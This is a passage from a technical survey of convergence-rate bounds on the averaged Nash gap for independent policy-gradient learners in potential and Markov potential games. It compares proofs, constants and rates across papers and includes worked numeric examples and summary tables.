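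The comparison policy on the right is a new best response in every round. Ding and colleagues relate this to dynamic regret, which they trace to Zinkevich (2003) and in which the comparator changes over time. They consider dynamic regret suitable for independent learners because their environment keeps changing.

The averaged gap is never smaller than ordinary regret, and it can be large even when an algorithm's ordinary regret is low. Suppose that in the matching game, agent 2 plays action 1 for the first half of a run and action 2 for the second half, while agent 1 randomises evenly throughout. Agent 1 earns 0.5 per round. No fixed policy would have earned more, so agent 1's ordinary regret is zero. A best response in each round would have earned 1, so agent 1's averaged gap is 0.5.

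A second variant changes the order in which one averages over time and picks the worst agent. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Convergence Rates for Localized Actor-Critic in Networked Markov Potential Games*, average each agent's own gap over the run and then take the largest of these averages. They call the result the averaged Nash regret and prove that, with $n$ agents,

$$\frac1n\,\text{Nash regret} \;\le\; \text{averaged Nash regret} \;\le\; \text{Nash regret}.$$

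The right-hand inequality holds because Nash regret is computed from the worst agent at each step, which can change from step to step. The left-hand one holds because the largest gap at any step is at most the sum of all the agents' gaps. If two agents take turns having a gap of 1 while the other has none, Nash regret is 1 and the variant is 0.5, so the two can differ by the full factor of $n$. This matters when there are many agents, because Zhou and colleagues prove a bound on their variant that does not depend on the number of agents, but converting it into a bound on Nash regret multiplies it by $n$.

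### From the potential to the average

We consider a one-state potential game whose potential lies between 0 and $\phi_{\max}$. At step $k$, the potential is $\Phi_k$ and the Nash gap is $g_k$. The argument has three steps.

1. Show that each update raises the potential by at least some increasing function $h$ of the current gap: $\Phi_{k+1}-\Phi_k \ge h(g_k)$.
2. Add up these inequalities for $k = 0, \dots, K-1$.
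3. On the left, every intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum telescopes to $\Phi_K - \Phi_0$, which is at most $\phi_{\max}$.

The result is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} h(g_k) \;\le\; \Phi_K-\Phi_0 \;\le\; \phi_{\max}.$$

The right-hand side does not grow with $K$, so the average of $h(g_k)$ is at most $\phi_{\max}/K$. The inequality for step $k$ contains the gap at that step and the potential before and after it, but not the gap at the next step, so the bound holds whether the gaps rise or fall.

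Only the first step is difficult. How fast the average gap must shrink depends on whether $h$ is proportional to the gap or to its square.

### When each rise controls the squared gap

Zhang and colleagues prove a squared version for natural policy gradient. Let $\eta$ be the step size, $A_i(a)$ the advantage of action $a$ for agent $i$, and $Z_i = \sum_a \pi_i(a)\,e^{\eta A_i(a)}$ the constant that normalizes the agent's probabilities after a step. They show that if $\eta$ is small enough, the potential rises by at least $\frac1\eta\sum_i \ln Z_i$.

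The square comes from expanding the exponential. The first-order term in $Z_i$ is the average advantage under the agent's own policy, which is always zero. What remains is second-order, and the agent's best actions alone contribute at least $\frac{c}{2}\,\eta^2(\max_a A_i(a))^2$ to it, where $c$ is the smallest probability that any agent puts on its currently best actions during the run. In a one-state game, the largest advantage of any agent is the Nash gap. After a lower bound on the logarithm, this gives

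$$\Phi_{k+1}-\Phi_k \;\ge\; \frac{c\,\eta}{3}\,g_k^2 .$$

Alatur, Barakat and He (2024), in *Independent Policy Mirror Descent for Markov Potential Games*, keep this part of the proof but control the interference between simultaneous updates more tightly. Their step size can shrink like $1/\sqrt n$ as the number of agents grows, instead of $1/n$. For one state and a potential between 0 and 1, it is $\eta = 1/(2\sqrt n)$, and summing over steps gives

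$$\frac1K\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k^2 \le \frac{6\sqrt n}{cK}, \qquad\text{hence}\qquad \frac1K\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k \le \sqrt{\frac{6\sqrt n}{cK}}.$$

The second inequality follows from the first by Cauchy–Schwarz, which implies that an average is at most the square root of the average square. The bound on the averaged gap therefore shrinks as $1/\sqrt K$, so halving it takes four times as many steps.

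Plain softmax gradient ascent also has a bound on the average squared gap, but with a worse constant. Each step raises the potential by at least $\frac{\eta}{2}$ times the squared length of its gradient. Zhang and colleagues show that, in a one-state game, the gradient's length is at least $c/\sqrt{|\mathcal A_i|}$ times agent $i$'s gap. Squaring this gives a bound with $c^2$ where the NPG bound has $c$, because the plain gradient with respect to an action's score is proportional to that action's current probability.

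A squared inequality gives a stronger result for a single learner. The learner's gap falls by exactly as much as its value rises, so $g_{k+1} \le g_k - C g_k^2$ for some constant $C$. Dividing through gives $1/g_{k+1} \ge 1/g_k + C$, and after $K$ steps the gap is at most $1/(CK)$. This rate is faster and applies to the final policy. With several learners, the gap need not fall by as much as the potential rises, so this recursion is unavailable. Zhang and colleagues instead use the standard argument for non-convex optimisation, where theorists likewise average squared gradient lengths because the gradient need not shrink at every step.

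### When each rise controls the gap itself

Sun and colleagues obtain an average of order $1/K$ by comparing the potential's rise with the gap instead of its square. They begin with the gain each agent would make from its own NPG step if the others kept their old policies,

$$u_i = \sum_a \big(\pi_i^{k+1}(a)-\pi_i^k(a)\big)\,\bar r_i^{\,k}(a),$$

where $\bar r_i^{\,k}(a)$ is the action's expected reward against the others' policies at step $k$. This gain is never negative. Their first lemma states that for $\eta < 1/\sqrt n$,

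$$\Phi_{k+1}-\Phi_k \;\ge\; (1-\sqrt n\,\eta)\sum_{i} u_i .$$

The proof switches the agents from old to new policies one at a time. Each switch changes the potential by the switching agent's change in reward. This change may differ from $u_i$, the agent's gain from switching alone, because some of the other agents have already switched. The difference is at most the distance agent $i$ moved times the distance the others moved, and for NPG the gains limit these distances. An NPG step changes the logarithm of each probability by $\eta\,\bar r_i^{\,k}(a)$ minus a constant. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the old policy to the new one, plus the divergence in the opposite direction, therefore equals $\eta u_i$. The differences add up to at most $\sqrt n\,\eta\sum_i u_i$, so with $\eta = 1/(2\sqrt n)$ the potential rises by at least half of $\sum_i u_i$.

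The second lemma compares an NPG step with a full best response. If the step size went to infinity while the others' policies stayed fixed, NPG would move all of an agent's probability to its best actions, and the agent would gain its entire gap. A finite step closes only part of it. Let $\delta$ be the difference in expected reward between an agent's best and second-best actions. Sun and colleagues show that one step closes at least the fraction

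$$1-\frac{1}{1+c\,(e^{\eta\delta}-1)} \;\ge\; \frac{c\,\delta\,\eta}{1+c\,\delta\,\eta}.$$

With two actions, the expression on the left is the exact fraction when $c$ and $\delta$ are the agent's values at that step. The step multiplies the odds of the better action by $e^{\eta\delta}$, which lowers the probability of the worse action, and the gap shrinks in proportion to that probability.

The Nash gap is at most the sum of the agents' own gaps. Putting the two lemmas together with $\eta = 1/(2\sqrt n)$ gives

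$$g_k \;\le\; 2\Big(1+\frac{2\sqrt n}{c\,\delta_K}\Big)\big(\Phi_{k+1}-\Phi_k\big),$$

where $\delta_K$ is the smallest value of $\delta$ for any agent in the first $K$ steps. Summing and telescoping then gives their theorem for one-state games:

$$\frac1K\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k \;\le\; \frac{2\phi_{\max}}{K}\Big(1+\frac{2\sqrt n}{c\,\delta_K}\Big).$$

The size of the action sets does not appear, and the number of agents enters only through $\sqrt n$.

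A single agent with two actions shows how closely the two versions are related. Its gap is $g = (1-c)\delta$, where $\delta$ is the difference in reward between the actions and $c$ is the probability of the better one. A small step closes a fraction of about $\eta c\delta$ of that gap, so the agent gains about $\eta c\,\delta\,g$. Since $\delta$ is at least as large as $g$, the gain is also at least about $\eta c\,g^2$. The squared version replaces $\delta$ with the gap, which makes the bound loose when the agent nearly always plays its better action, because the gap is then close to zero while $\delta$ may still be large. The linear version keeps $\delta$, but its bound is limited by the smallest value $\delta$ takes.

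### What c and delta measure

The constants $c$ and $\delta$ describe how quickly an agent can achieve the gain available to it. NPG multiplies existing probabilities, so an agent that has almost abandoned its best action needs many steps to bring it back, which is why a small $c$ weakens the bound. The reward difference $\delta$ determines how fast the odds of the best action grow, so the agent shifts probability slowly between two actions with nearly equal rewards.

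Even when the policies start uniform, $c$ can fall close to zero. Zhang and colleagues ran NPG on a one-state game in which two agents, one with three actions and the other with two, share every reward. The policies started uniform, so each agent's best action had probability at least one third. But between about steps 100 and 400, $c$ and the gradient were both close to zero while the Nash gap was not. An action's probability can fall this low only after the agent has learned to avoid it, so at least one agent's best action was now one it had earlier learned to avoid.

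Zhang and colleagues show only that $c$ is positive. They assume that the stationary policies (those where the gradient is zero) are isolated from one another, and prove that the run then converges to a Nash equilibrium. Every action an agent still uses at that equilibrium is a best action, so the agent's total probability on best actions approaches one. Softmax policies give every action some probability at every step, so the smallest value of this total over the run is above zero. The proof gives no number for this minimum, and one cannot compute $c$ without knowing the run. Alatur and colleagues list removing $c$ from their own bound as an open problem.

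The other constant, $\delta$, can make the linear bound fail more completely. Whenever an agent's best action changes, its two leading actions pass through a tie, where $\delta$ is zero. This happened in the matching-game run where the gap fell, rose and fell again. In continuous time, the smallest $\delta$ on that path is zero, so the linear bound is infinite. With discrete steps, the smallest $\delta$ depends on how close the iterates come to the tie.

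Sun and colleagues acknowledge that $\delta$ has no general lower bound, but they argue that a brief dip does little harm in practice. In their synthetic game, three agents with three, four and five actions shared randomly drawn rewards. The probability the agents placed on best actions rose towards one, and $\delta$ settled above zero. In other games they constructed, convergence was faster when the limiting $\delta$ was larger.

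They also have a version of the theorem that depends on the limit of $\delta$, written $\delta^*$, instead of its minimum. If $\delta^*$ is positive, there is some step $K'$ after which $\delta$ is always at least $\delta^*/2$. The linear argument covers the steps after $K'$, and each earlier step contributes at most the largest possible gap. In a one-state game this gives

$$\frac1K\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k \;\le\; \frac{2\phi_{\max}}{K}\Big(1+\frac{4\sqrt n}{c\,\delta^*}+\frac{K'}{2}\Big).$$

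Alatur and colleagues object that such a rate holds only after an unknown number of steps, whereas their $1/\sqrt K$ bound holds from the first step. The formula above also holds for every $K$, but nobody can evaluate it in advance because $K'$ depends on the run.

The constants can also be extremely bad. *(Doubly) Exponential Lower Bounds for Follow the Regularized Leader in Potential Games* (2026) shows that a family of online algorithms, including multiplicative weights, can need exponentially many steps in potential games. If multiplicative weights with the step size above takes that long to reach a small gap in a game, the theorem of Sun and colleagues can hold there only if $c\,\delta_K$ is exponentially small.

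### The bounds in the matching game

The matching game is simple enough to compare the bounds with the actual sum of the gaps. Take the earlier run from $p = 0.51$ with $\eta = 1/(2\sqrt2)$. Since $p$ only rises, $c$ is its starting value, 0.51. The reward difference $\delta$ is $2p-1$, which is also smallest at the start, at 0.02. With $\phi_{\max}=1$ and $n=2$, the linear theorem gives

$$\frac{2}{K}\Big(1+\frac{2\sqrt2}{0.51\times0.02}\Big) \approx \frac{557}{K}.$$

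No gap in this game can exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative until step 557, long after the run ends.

A short calculation gives the true sum in continuous time. Per step, $p$ rises by about $\eta\,p(1-p)(2p-1)$, and the gap is $(2p-1)(1-p)$. The gap is therefore the rise in $p$ divided by $\eta p$, and the sum over the whole run from a starting value $p_0$ is

$$\frac1\eta\int_{p_0}^{1}\frac{dp}{p} = \frac{\ln(1/p_0)}{\eta},$$

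which is 1.90 for $p_0 = 0.51$. Adding up the gaps of the actual discrete steps gives 2.03. The averaged gap is thus about $2/K$ once the run has settled, roughly 270 times smaller than the bound. Before that, the averaged gap itself goes up, from 0.0098 after one step to about 0.066 after 27, because the later gaps are larger than the first one.

Starting closer to the saddle at one half makes the comparison much worse:

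| Starting $p$ | Linear bound, times $K$ | Bound using $\delta^*$, times $K$ | Actual sum of gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9.9 | 15 | 0.34 |
| 0.6 | 49 | 28 | 1.56 |
| 0.51 | 557 | 45 | 2.03 |
| 0.501 | 5,648 | 60 | 2.08 |
| 0.5001 | 56,559 | 74 | 2.08 |

Each tenfold reduction in the starting distance from one half multiplies the linear bound by about ten, so the bound grows without limit. The actual sum hardly changes because, although a closer start keeps the agents near the saddle for longer, the gaps there are so small that nearly all of the sum comes from later in the run. In continuous time, the sum cannot exceed $\ln 2/\eta$, or 1.96.

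This growth comes from applying the worst step's factor to the entire run, not from the individual inequalities. At the first step from $p = 0.51$, the gap is 127 times the rise in the potential, and the theorem allows for a factor of 557. By the time the gap peaks, it is only 3.5 times the rise, and most of the potential's rise takes place in the middle of the run. With each step's own values of $c$ and $\delta$, the same two lemmas bound the sum of the gaps by about 9, and the bound stays below 10 however close to one half the agents start. The version with $\delta^*$ achieves part of this improvement. In this game $\delta^*$ is 1 and $K'$ is 21 for the start at 0.51, and starting ten times closer to one half adds only about 14 to the bound.

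The squared version does not contain $\delta$, so it has no trouble near the saddle. From $p = 0.51$ it gives an averaged gap of at most $4.08/\sqrt K$, and the constant rises only to 4.12 as the start approaches one half. It is also far from tight, because it allows the squared gaps to sum to 16.6 and they actually sum to about 0.17. Even so, it is the better of the two main bounds for a long time:

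| Steps $K$ | Actual averaged gap | Squared version | Linear version | Linear version using $\delta^*$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.020 | 0.41 | 5.6 | 0.45 |
| 10,000 | 0.00020 | 0.041 | 0.056 | 0.0045 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0000020 | 0.0041 | 0.00056 | 0.000045 |

The linear version has a faster rate, but it overtakes the squared one only after about 18,600 steps. From a start at 0.501, overtaking it takes about 1.9 million steps.

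## Which averaged rates are proved for Markov potential games?

With exact gradients, the proved rates for the averaged gap in Markov potential games are the same two as in one-state games, $1/\sqrt K$ and $1/K$. The rates are slower when agents estimate their gradients from play. The constants are also larger than in one-state games, partly because an agent may be able to gain in rarely visited states.

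### What states add to the proof

In a game with several states, the gap and the rise in the potential weight the states differently. By the performance difference lemma, an agent's gain from a best response is the sum of its advantages over the states it would visit after deviating. By the same lemma, the potential's rise in one learning step is a sum over the states the agents visit under their new joint policy. Suppose the agents spend 0.5% of the discounted time in some state under the new policy, but an agent that deviated would spend nearly all its time there. An improvement in that state then counts almost 200 times as much in the gap as in the potential.

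Zhang and colleagues and Sun and colleagues control this difference with the mismatch coefficient

$$M = \sup_\pi \max_s \frac{1}{d_\rho^\pi(s)},$$

the inverse of the smallest share of discounted time that any state gets under any joint policy. They assume that this share is positive, so the agents visit every state whatever they do. Without the assumption, an agent could have a large gain available in a state where improvements never show up in the potential. The assumption holds if play can start in any state, because $d_\rho^\pi(s)$ is at least $(1-\gamma)\rho(s)$. In a two-state game with $\gamma = 0.99$ and equally likely starting states, each state gets at least 0.5% of the time, so $M$ is at most 200. It is never below the number of states, since the shares add up to one.

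The rest of the proof follows the one-state version. In each state, an NPG step closes a fraction of the available advantage that depends on $c$ and $\delta$, which are now minima over states as well as over agents and steps. Let $u_i(s)$ be the average of agent $i$'s old advantages in state $s$, weighted by its new action probabilities. With step size $\eta = (1-\gamma)^2/(2\sqrt n\,\phi_{\max})$, Sun and colleagues show that each step raises the potential by at least

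$$\frac{1}{2(1-\gamma)}\;\mathbb E_{s}\Big[\sum_i u_i(s)\Big],$$

where the expectation weights each state by its share of discounted time under the new joint policy. Replacing these visit weights with the ones that follow a deviation costs at most a factor of $M$. Telescoping then gives their main theorem:

$$\frac1K\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k \;\le\; \frac{2M\phi_{\max}}{K(1-\gamma)}\Big(1+\frac{2\sqrt n\,\phi_{\max}}{c\,\delta_K(1-\gamma)}\Big).$$

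Here $\phi_{\max}$ is the largest one-step potential, so the long-run potential is at most $\phi_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$.

The bound can be very large. For a game with the dimensions of the facility game (eight agents, two states and $\gamma = 0.99$), if $\phi_{\max}=1$, $c = 0.25$ and $\delta_K = 0.1$, the bound is about 9 million divided by $K$, even with $M$ at its minimum of 2. No gap in this game can exceed 100, so the bound is uninformative for the first 90,000 steps. It guarantees an averaged gap of 1 only after 9 million steps.

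### The rates side by side

*Convex Markov Games and Beyond* (Barakat, Panageas and Varvitsiotis, 2026) extends these results to agents whose goals are not sums of rewards. *Convergence to Nash Equilibrium and No-regret Guarantee in (Markov) Potential Games* (Dong, Wang and Yu, 2024) extends them to agents that observe only the costs they incur.

Papers state their results in different forms. Dong and colleagues define Nash regret as a total, so their bound of order $T^{4/5}$ corresponds to an average of order $T^{-1/5}$. Other papers give the number of steps or samples needed to reach accuracy $\epsilon$, and a number of order $\epsilon^{-p}$ corresponds to a rate of $T^{-1/p}$. The table gives the results of Leonardos and colleagues as converted to Nash regret by Alatur and colleagues (exact gradients) and Dong and colleagues (sampled gradients).

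In the table, $K$ is the number of learning steps and $T$ is the length of a sampled run, as defined in each paper. A log-barrier is an extra term in each agent's objective that keeps the agent's action probabilities away from zero.

| Source and update | Feedback | Quantity bounded | Rate | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leonardos and colleagues, projected gradient | Exact | Averaged gap | $K^{-1/2}$ | All states visited |
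| Ding and colleagues, projected steps along $\bar Q_i$ | Exact | Averaged gap | $K^{-1/4}$ or $K^{-1/2}$, by step size | Finitely many states or a finite mismatch coefficient |
| Zhang and colleagues, softmax gradient and NPG | Exact | Average squared gap | $K^{-1}$, hence $K^{-1/2}$ for the averaged gap | All states visited, isolated stationary policies |
| Zhang and colleagues, softmax gradient with log-barrier | Exact | Smallest gap of the run | $K^{-1/2}$ | All states visited, barrier weight matched to the target |
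| Zhang and colleagues, NPG with log-barrier | Exact | Averaged gap | $K^{-1/2}$ | All states visited, barrier weight matched to the target |
| Sun and colleagues, NPG | Exact | Averaged gap | $K^{-1}$ | All states visited, isolated stationary policies, and either $\delta$ bounded above zero or a positive limit $\delta^*$ with an unknown threshold $K'$ |
| Alatur and colleagues, projected steps along $\bar Q_i$ | Exact | Averaged gap | $K^{-1/2}$ | All states visited |
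| Alatur and colleagues, NPG | Exact | Averaged gap | $K^{-1/2}$ | All states visited, isolated stationary policies |
| Barakat and colleagues, projected gradient | Exact | Averaged gap | $K^{-1/2}$ | All states visited, smooth concave utilities |
| Leonardos and colleagues, projected gradient | Sampled | Averaged gap | $T^{-1/6}$ | Finite mismatch coefficient |
| Ding and colleagues, projected steps along $\bar Q_i$ | Sampled | Expected averaged gap | $T^{-1/5}$ | $\bar Q_i$ linear in known features |
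| Dong and colleagues, Frank–Wolfe | Own costs | Averaged gap | $T^{-1/5}$ | Finite mismatch coefficient |
| Barakat and colleagues, projected gradient | Simulator | Averaged gap, with high probability | $T^{-1/4}$ | As with exact gradients |
| Barakat and colleagues, projected gradient | Own play | Expected gap of a uniformly drawn policy | $T^{-1/5}$ | As with exact gradients |
| Etesami, NPG in episodes | Own costs | Averaged gap, with high probability | $T^{-1/4}$ plus fixed terms | Exploring policies reach every state |
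| Etesami, NPG fully online | Own costs | Averaged gap, with high probability | $T^{-2/15}$ plus fixed terms | Exploring policies reach every state |

Halving a bound of order $K^{-1}$ requires a run twice as long. The run must be 4 times as long for $K^{-1/2}$, 32 times for $T^{-1/5}$ and about 180 times for $T^{-2/15}$. The averaged gap cannot shrink faster than $1/K$, because the first policy's gap $g_0$ alone contributes $g_0/K$. Sun and colleagues' theorem already has this rate, so any improvement on it must come from better constants or weaker conditions.

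### Exact gradients

Ding and colleagues obtain two rates because they bound the interaction between simultaneous updates in two ways. The rate of $K^{-1/4}$ requires a step size that shrinks as $1/\sqrt K$, so someone has to fix the length of the run in advance. The rate of $K^{-1/2}$ allows a constant step size, but its bound contains the square of $\min(\kappa_\rho, S)$, where $S$ is the number of states and $\kappa_\rho$ is the largest ratio of $d_\rho^\pi(s)$ to $\rho(s)$. The slower bound contains only the square root of a smaller coefficient,

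$$\tilde\kappa_\rho = \inf_\nu \sup_\pi \max_s \frac{d_\rho^\pi(s)}{\nu(s)},$$

which compares the agents' visits with the most favourable reference distribution $\nu$ instead of the starting distribution. This coefficient is never larger than the number of states, while $M$ is never smaller. The slower bound can therefore be the better one in games with many states.

When all agents share one reward function, Ding and colleagues get both the faster rate and the smaller coefficient. Alatur and colleagues extend this to Markov potential games whose potential is a discounted sum of one-step terms. Neither Ding and colleagues nor Leonardos and colleagues assume that the potential has this form, so their results cover a class of games that is at least as broad. Sun and colleagues say it is an open question whether that class is broader. They also prove a version of their own theorem without this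 assumption. It keeps the $1/K$ rate, but $\sqrt n$ becomes $n$, the number of actions enters the bound, and the main term grows with the fourth power of $M$.

Alatur and colleagues focus on the number of agents. For an averaged gap of at most $\epsilon$, their two updates need

$$\frac{288\,\phi_{\max}^2\,\tilde\kappa_\rho\sum_i|\mathcal A_i|}{(1-\gamma)^4\epsilon^2}\ \text{ (projected)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{12\,\phi_{\max}^2\,\tilde\kappa_\rho\sqrt n}{(1-\gamma)^4\,c\,\epsilon^2}\ \text{ (NPG)}$$

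steps. The first count grows in proportion to the number of agents and their actions. The second grows only with $\sqrt n$ and does not depend on the number of actions, but it contains $c$. With eight agents and four actions each, NPG has the smaller guarantee as long as $c$ is above about 0.004. For the earlier example with $c = 0.25$, NPG needs about 14 billion steps to guarantee an averaged gap of 1, compared with 9 million under Sun and colleagues' theorem. The difference comes mostly from the extra powers of $1/(1-\gamma)$.

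Zhang and colleagues remove $c$ with the log-barrier, which adds $\lambda\sum_{s,a_i}\log\pi_i(a_i\mid s)$ to each agent's objective. The sum does not weight states by how often the agents visit them, so each agent can compute its term from its own policy alone. Under NPG, the barrier keeps every action probability above a positive floor that depends on $\lambda$, $M$, $\gamma$ and the number of actions. The resulting bound is

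$$\frac1K\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}g_k \;\le\; \frac{9\,\big(\tilde\Phi_K-\tilde\Phi_0\big)}{\eta\lambda K}+\lambda M\max_i|\mathcal A_i|,$$

where $\tilde\Phi$ is the potential plus all the agents' barrier terms. The second term does not shrink with $K$, because the barrier also pulls the policies away from equilibrium. To reach accuracy $\epsilon$, one must choose $\lambda$ in proportion to $\epsilon$, which puts $\epsilon$ in the denominator of the first term and raises the number of steps to order $1/\epsilon^2$. For plain softmax gradient with a barrier, Zhang and colleagues bound only the smallest gap of the run, and they need more steps by a factor of the largest number of actions.

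Barakat and colleagues let an agent's utility be any smooth concave function of how often the agents visit each state and take each action there. An agent might want to spread its visits evenly in order to explore, or to match the visits of an expert. Such goals have no fixed reward function, so the usual value functions are not available. Barakat and colleagues prove instead that an agent's possible gain is at most a mismatch coefficient $C$ times the largest first-order gain along its gradient. If the game has a potential, the averaged gap is at most $\epsilon$ after

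$$\frac{32\,C^2\beta\,(\Phi_{\max}-\Phi_{\min})}{(1-\gamma)^2\epsilon^2}$$

steps, where $\beta$ measures how quickly the gradients change. The constant $\beta$ depends on the sum of the agents' action counts, not on the number of joint actions, and the bound does not contain $c$.

### The conditions behind the faster rate

Every bound in the table for NPG with exact gradients and no barrier assumes that stationary policies are isolated, which ensures that $c$ is positive. This assumption fails in some simple games, such as those where an agent has two interchangeable actions. Moving probability from one to the other changes nothing, so stationary policies that use them form continuous families. Zhang and colleagues consider the assumption conservative and leave open whether convergence holds without it. The table's bounds for projected methods do not require it.

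The $1/K$ rate also needs control of $\delta$. With several states, the version by Sun and colleagues that uses the limit $\delta^*$ and the threshold $K'$ becomes

$$\frac1K\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k \;\le\; \frac{2M\phi_{\max}}{K(1-\gamma)}\Big(1+\frac{4\sqrt n\,\phi_{\max}}{c\,\delta^*(1-\gamma)}+\frac{K'}{2M}\Big).$$

In the earlier example, a single gap can be as large as 100, so a threshold of 10,000 steps could add as much as a million to the numerator.

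A positive $\delta^*$ generally means that every agent has a clear best action in every state at the limit, including states the agents rarely visit. If the run approached an equilibrium where an agent mixes two actions, the advantages of those actions would become equal in the limit and $\delta$ would usually tend to zero. In one-state games such equilibria are typically saddles, which learning almost always avoids, so a positive $\delta^*$ is more plausible there. But a deterministic equilibrium can also have $\delta^* = 0$ if an unused action is exactly as good as the one the agent plays.

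### Why learning can stall

The other constant, $c$, is smallest near deterministic joint policies that are not equilibria. Under softmax, the gradient for an action is proportional to that action's probability, so an action with zero probability never gains any, however good it is. All deterministic policies are therefore stationary, even those that are not equilibria. Zhang and colleagues prove that $c$ is 1 at stationary policies that are equilibria and 0 at all other stationary policies. Learning can slow considerably when a run passes close to a stationary policy that is not an equilibrium.

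The size of the slowdown depends on the update. Suppose an agent in a one-state game has two actions, with rewards 1 and 0, and the better one has probability 0.001. With a step size of 0.354, NPG multiplies the odds of the better action by 1.42 at each step and brings its probability to one half in 20 steps. Plain softmax policy gradient takes about 1,400 steps, because its steps are also proportional to that small probability.

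NPG can still stall for a long time if the probability has become extremely small. In a one-state game, the log-odds between two actions change at each step by $\eta$ times the difference in their rewards. If an agent learns to avoid an action for 1,000 steps and the reward difference then reverses but stays equally large, the agent needs about 1,000 steps to return to the action. While the agent is learning to avoid the action, $c$ falls exponentially with the number of steps, so a bound that contains $1/c$ greatly overstates the length of a single stall like this one.

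Zhang and colleagues compared four algorithms on the two-agent game they had designed to show NPG stalling, which they observed between steps 100 and 400. Plain gradient learning stalled similarly when they ran it longer. The versions with a log-barrier converged faster, though to slightly wrong policies. With the barrier, NPG's update divides by the action probabilities, which made it numerically unstable, so they had to cap every entry of the update at 1.

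A single agent can also stall. According to Zhang and colleagues, Li and colleagues showed in 2021 that $c$ can be exponentially small in the number of states even when the agent starts from a uniform policy, and that plain softmax policy gradient can then take exponential time. With one agent, NPG avoids this problem and reaches accuracy $\epsilon$ within order $1/((1-\gamma)^2\epsilon)$ steps, regardless of $c$. Sun and colleagues explain that this does not carry over to several agents because each agent's Fisher matrix cancels that agent's action probabilities but not the other agents'.

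### When agents estimate their gradients

The total number of rounds needed to learn from samples is the number of learning steps times the rounds played per step. Ding and colleagues have the agents play a batch of rounds with fixed policies, after which each agent estimates its $\bar Q_i$ by linear regression on known features. Their bound on the expected averaged gap is the exact-gradient bound plus a term proportional to the cube root of the regression error. Reducing that term to $\epsilon$ requires an error of order $\epsilon^3$, which takes order $\epsilon^{-3}$ rounds per step. With order $\epsilon^{-2}$ steps, the total is of order $\epsilon^{-5}$. The slower of their two exact-gradient rates gives a total of order $\epsilon^{-7}$.

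Barakat and colleagues' method needs order $\epsilon^{-4}$ samples if the agents have a simulator that can start from any state and joint action, because order $\epsilon^{-2}$ simulated trajectories per step are then enough. Agents that learn only from their own play have to explore, so the method keeps every action's probability at least of order $\epsilon$. The gradient estimate divides by these probabilities, which makes it noisier, so the batch grows to order $\epsilon^{-3}$ and the total is again $\epsilon^{-5}$. This last guarantee bounds the expected gap of a policy drawn uniformly from the run, which equals the expected averaged gap.

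Dong and colleagues reach the same order with a different update. Each agent keeps a running average of its past gradient estimates and moves a small fraction of its probability towards the action that looks best under that average. This Frank–Wolfe step needs no projection. Reusing old estimates reduces the noise, but old estimates become outdated as the other agents learn. The agents do not need to know the mismatch coefficient, whereas the constant step size of Ding and colleagues depends on it. Dong and colleagues also object that Ding and colleagues' assumption of linear features is unrealistic in Markov congestion games with tables of values. The objection seems too strong because, as Ding and colleagues point out, any finite table is linear if each state–action pair has its own feature.

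The most recent results are in Etesami's *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games*, from September 2026. In the episodic version, agents hold their policies fixed while they collect samples, and the averaged gap is of order $T^{-1/4}$, up to logarithms and fixed terms. The rate slows to $T^{-2/15}$ in the fully online version, where each agent receives a single cost at every time step and updates its policy only in the state it is visiting. Updates to each state therefore come at irregular times, and the frequency of visits changes as the agents learn.

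Both bounds contain terms that do not shrink with $T$, though neither contains a mismatch coefficient. These terms account for the error $\alpha$ in the potential, any bias in the estimates, and the transition sensitivity $\delta_P$, which is the most that one agent can change the distribution of the next state, in total variation distance, by changing its action. If $\delta_P$ is zero, a deviation does not change how often the agents visit each state, so each state has the same weight in the gap as in the potential and no correction is needed. If a single agent can decide the next state, $\delta_P$ is 1, and the bound may stay large even in a long run. Etesami also assumes that, whenever all agents explore enough, every state is reached within a fixed number of steps with at least a fixed probability, so the requirement that the agents visit every state remains in another form.

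All these rates are some way from the known lower bound. According to Dong and colleagues, Song and colleagues proved in 2021 that finding an $\epsilon$-equilibrium takes at least order $\epsilon^{-2}$ samples. Song and colleagues also gave an algorithm that needs order $\epsilon^{-3}$ samples, but its agents have to coordinate.

### Two experiments

Sun and colleagues compared NPG with three other algorithms in the random three-agent game described earlier, all with a step size of 0.1. One took projected steps along $\bar Q_i$. The other two were regularised forms of NPG, one with a log-barrier and one with an entropy bonus, which rewards more random policies. The regularised forms made good progress early but never reached an exact equilibrium. In this game $\delta$ had a positive limit, which is weak evidence that the theory's condition holds more widely. Randomly drawn rewards almost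 never tie, so $\delta$ is positive at every deterministic equilibrium, and the experiment was unlikely to produce a case where the condition fails.

The games in which a larger $\delta^*$ led to faster convergence were two-by-two games where both agents receive these rewards:

| | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays A | 1 | 2 |
| Agent 1 plays B | $3+\delta^*$ | 3 |

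Agent 1 always does better with B. Once agent 1 has settled on B, agent 2 gets $3+\delta^*$ from A and 3 from the other action. Sun and colleagues varied $\delta^*$ from 0.001 to 10. With $\delta^* = 0.001$, agent 2 takes a long time to settle on A, but it can gain at most 0.001 by switching at once, so the Nash gap is already tiny.

The second experiment used the facility game. The agents estimated their values from batches of 20 trajectories with 20 steps each. Both softmax methods converged faster than the methods that update probabilities directly, and NPG was the fastest. This supports NPG as a practical algorithm but does not directly test the $1/K$ theorem, which assumes exact gradients and a prescribed step size. Sun and colleagues used estimates and chose the softmax methods' step sizes by grid search. They also measured the distance between the agents' policies and equilibrium policies,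 not the averaged gap. The trajectories were short for a discount factor of 0.99, since the first 20 steps carry only about 18% of the total weight in an agent's value.

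## What can be averaged when the agents' interests conflict?

The bounds for potential games depend on a function that rises as the agents learn. Zero-sum games generally have no such function, because whatever one agent gains the other loses, and the averaged gap can stay large however long the agents learn. Theorists often prove instead that the average of the agents' policies approaches an equilibrium. Papers use the phrase "ergodic convergence" for both kinds of result. The averaged gap is the mean of the gaps of all the policies in the run, whereas the gap of the averaged policy is computed once, after the policies are averaged. Either quantity can be zero while the other is not.

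### Circling in matching pennies

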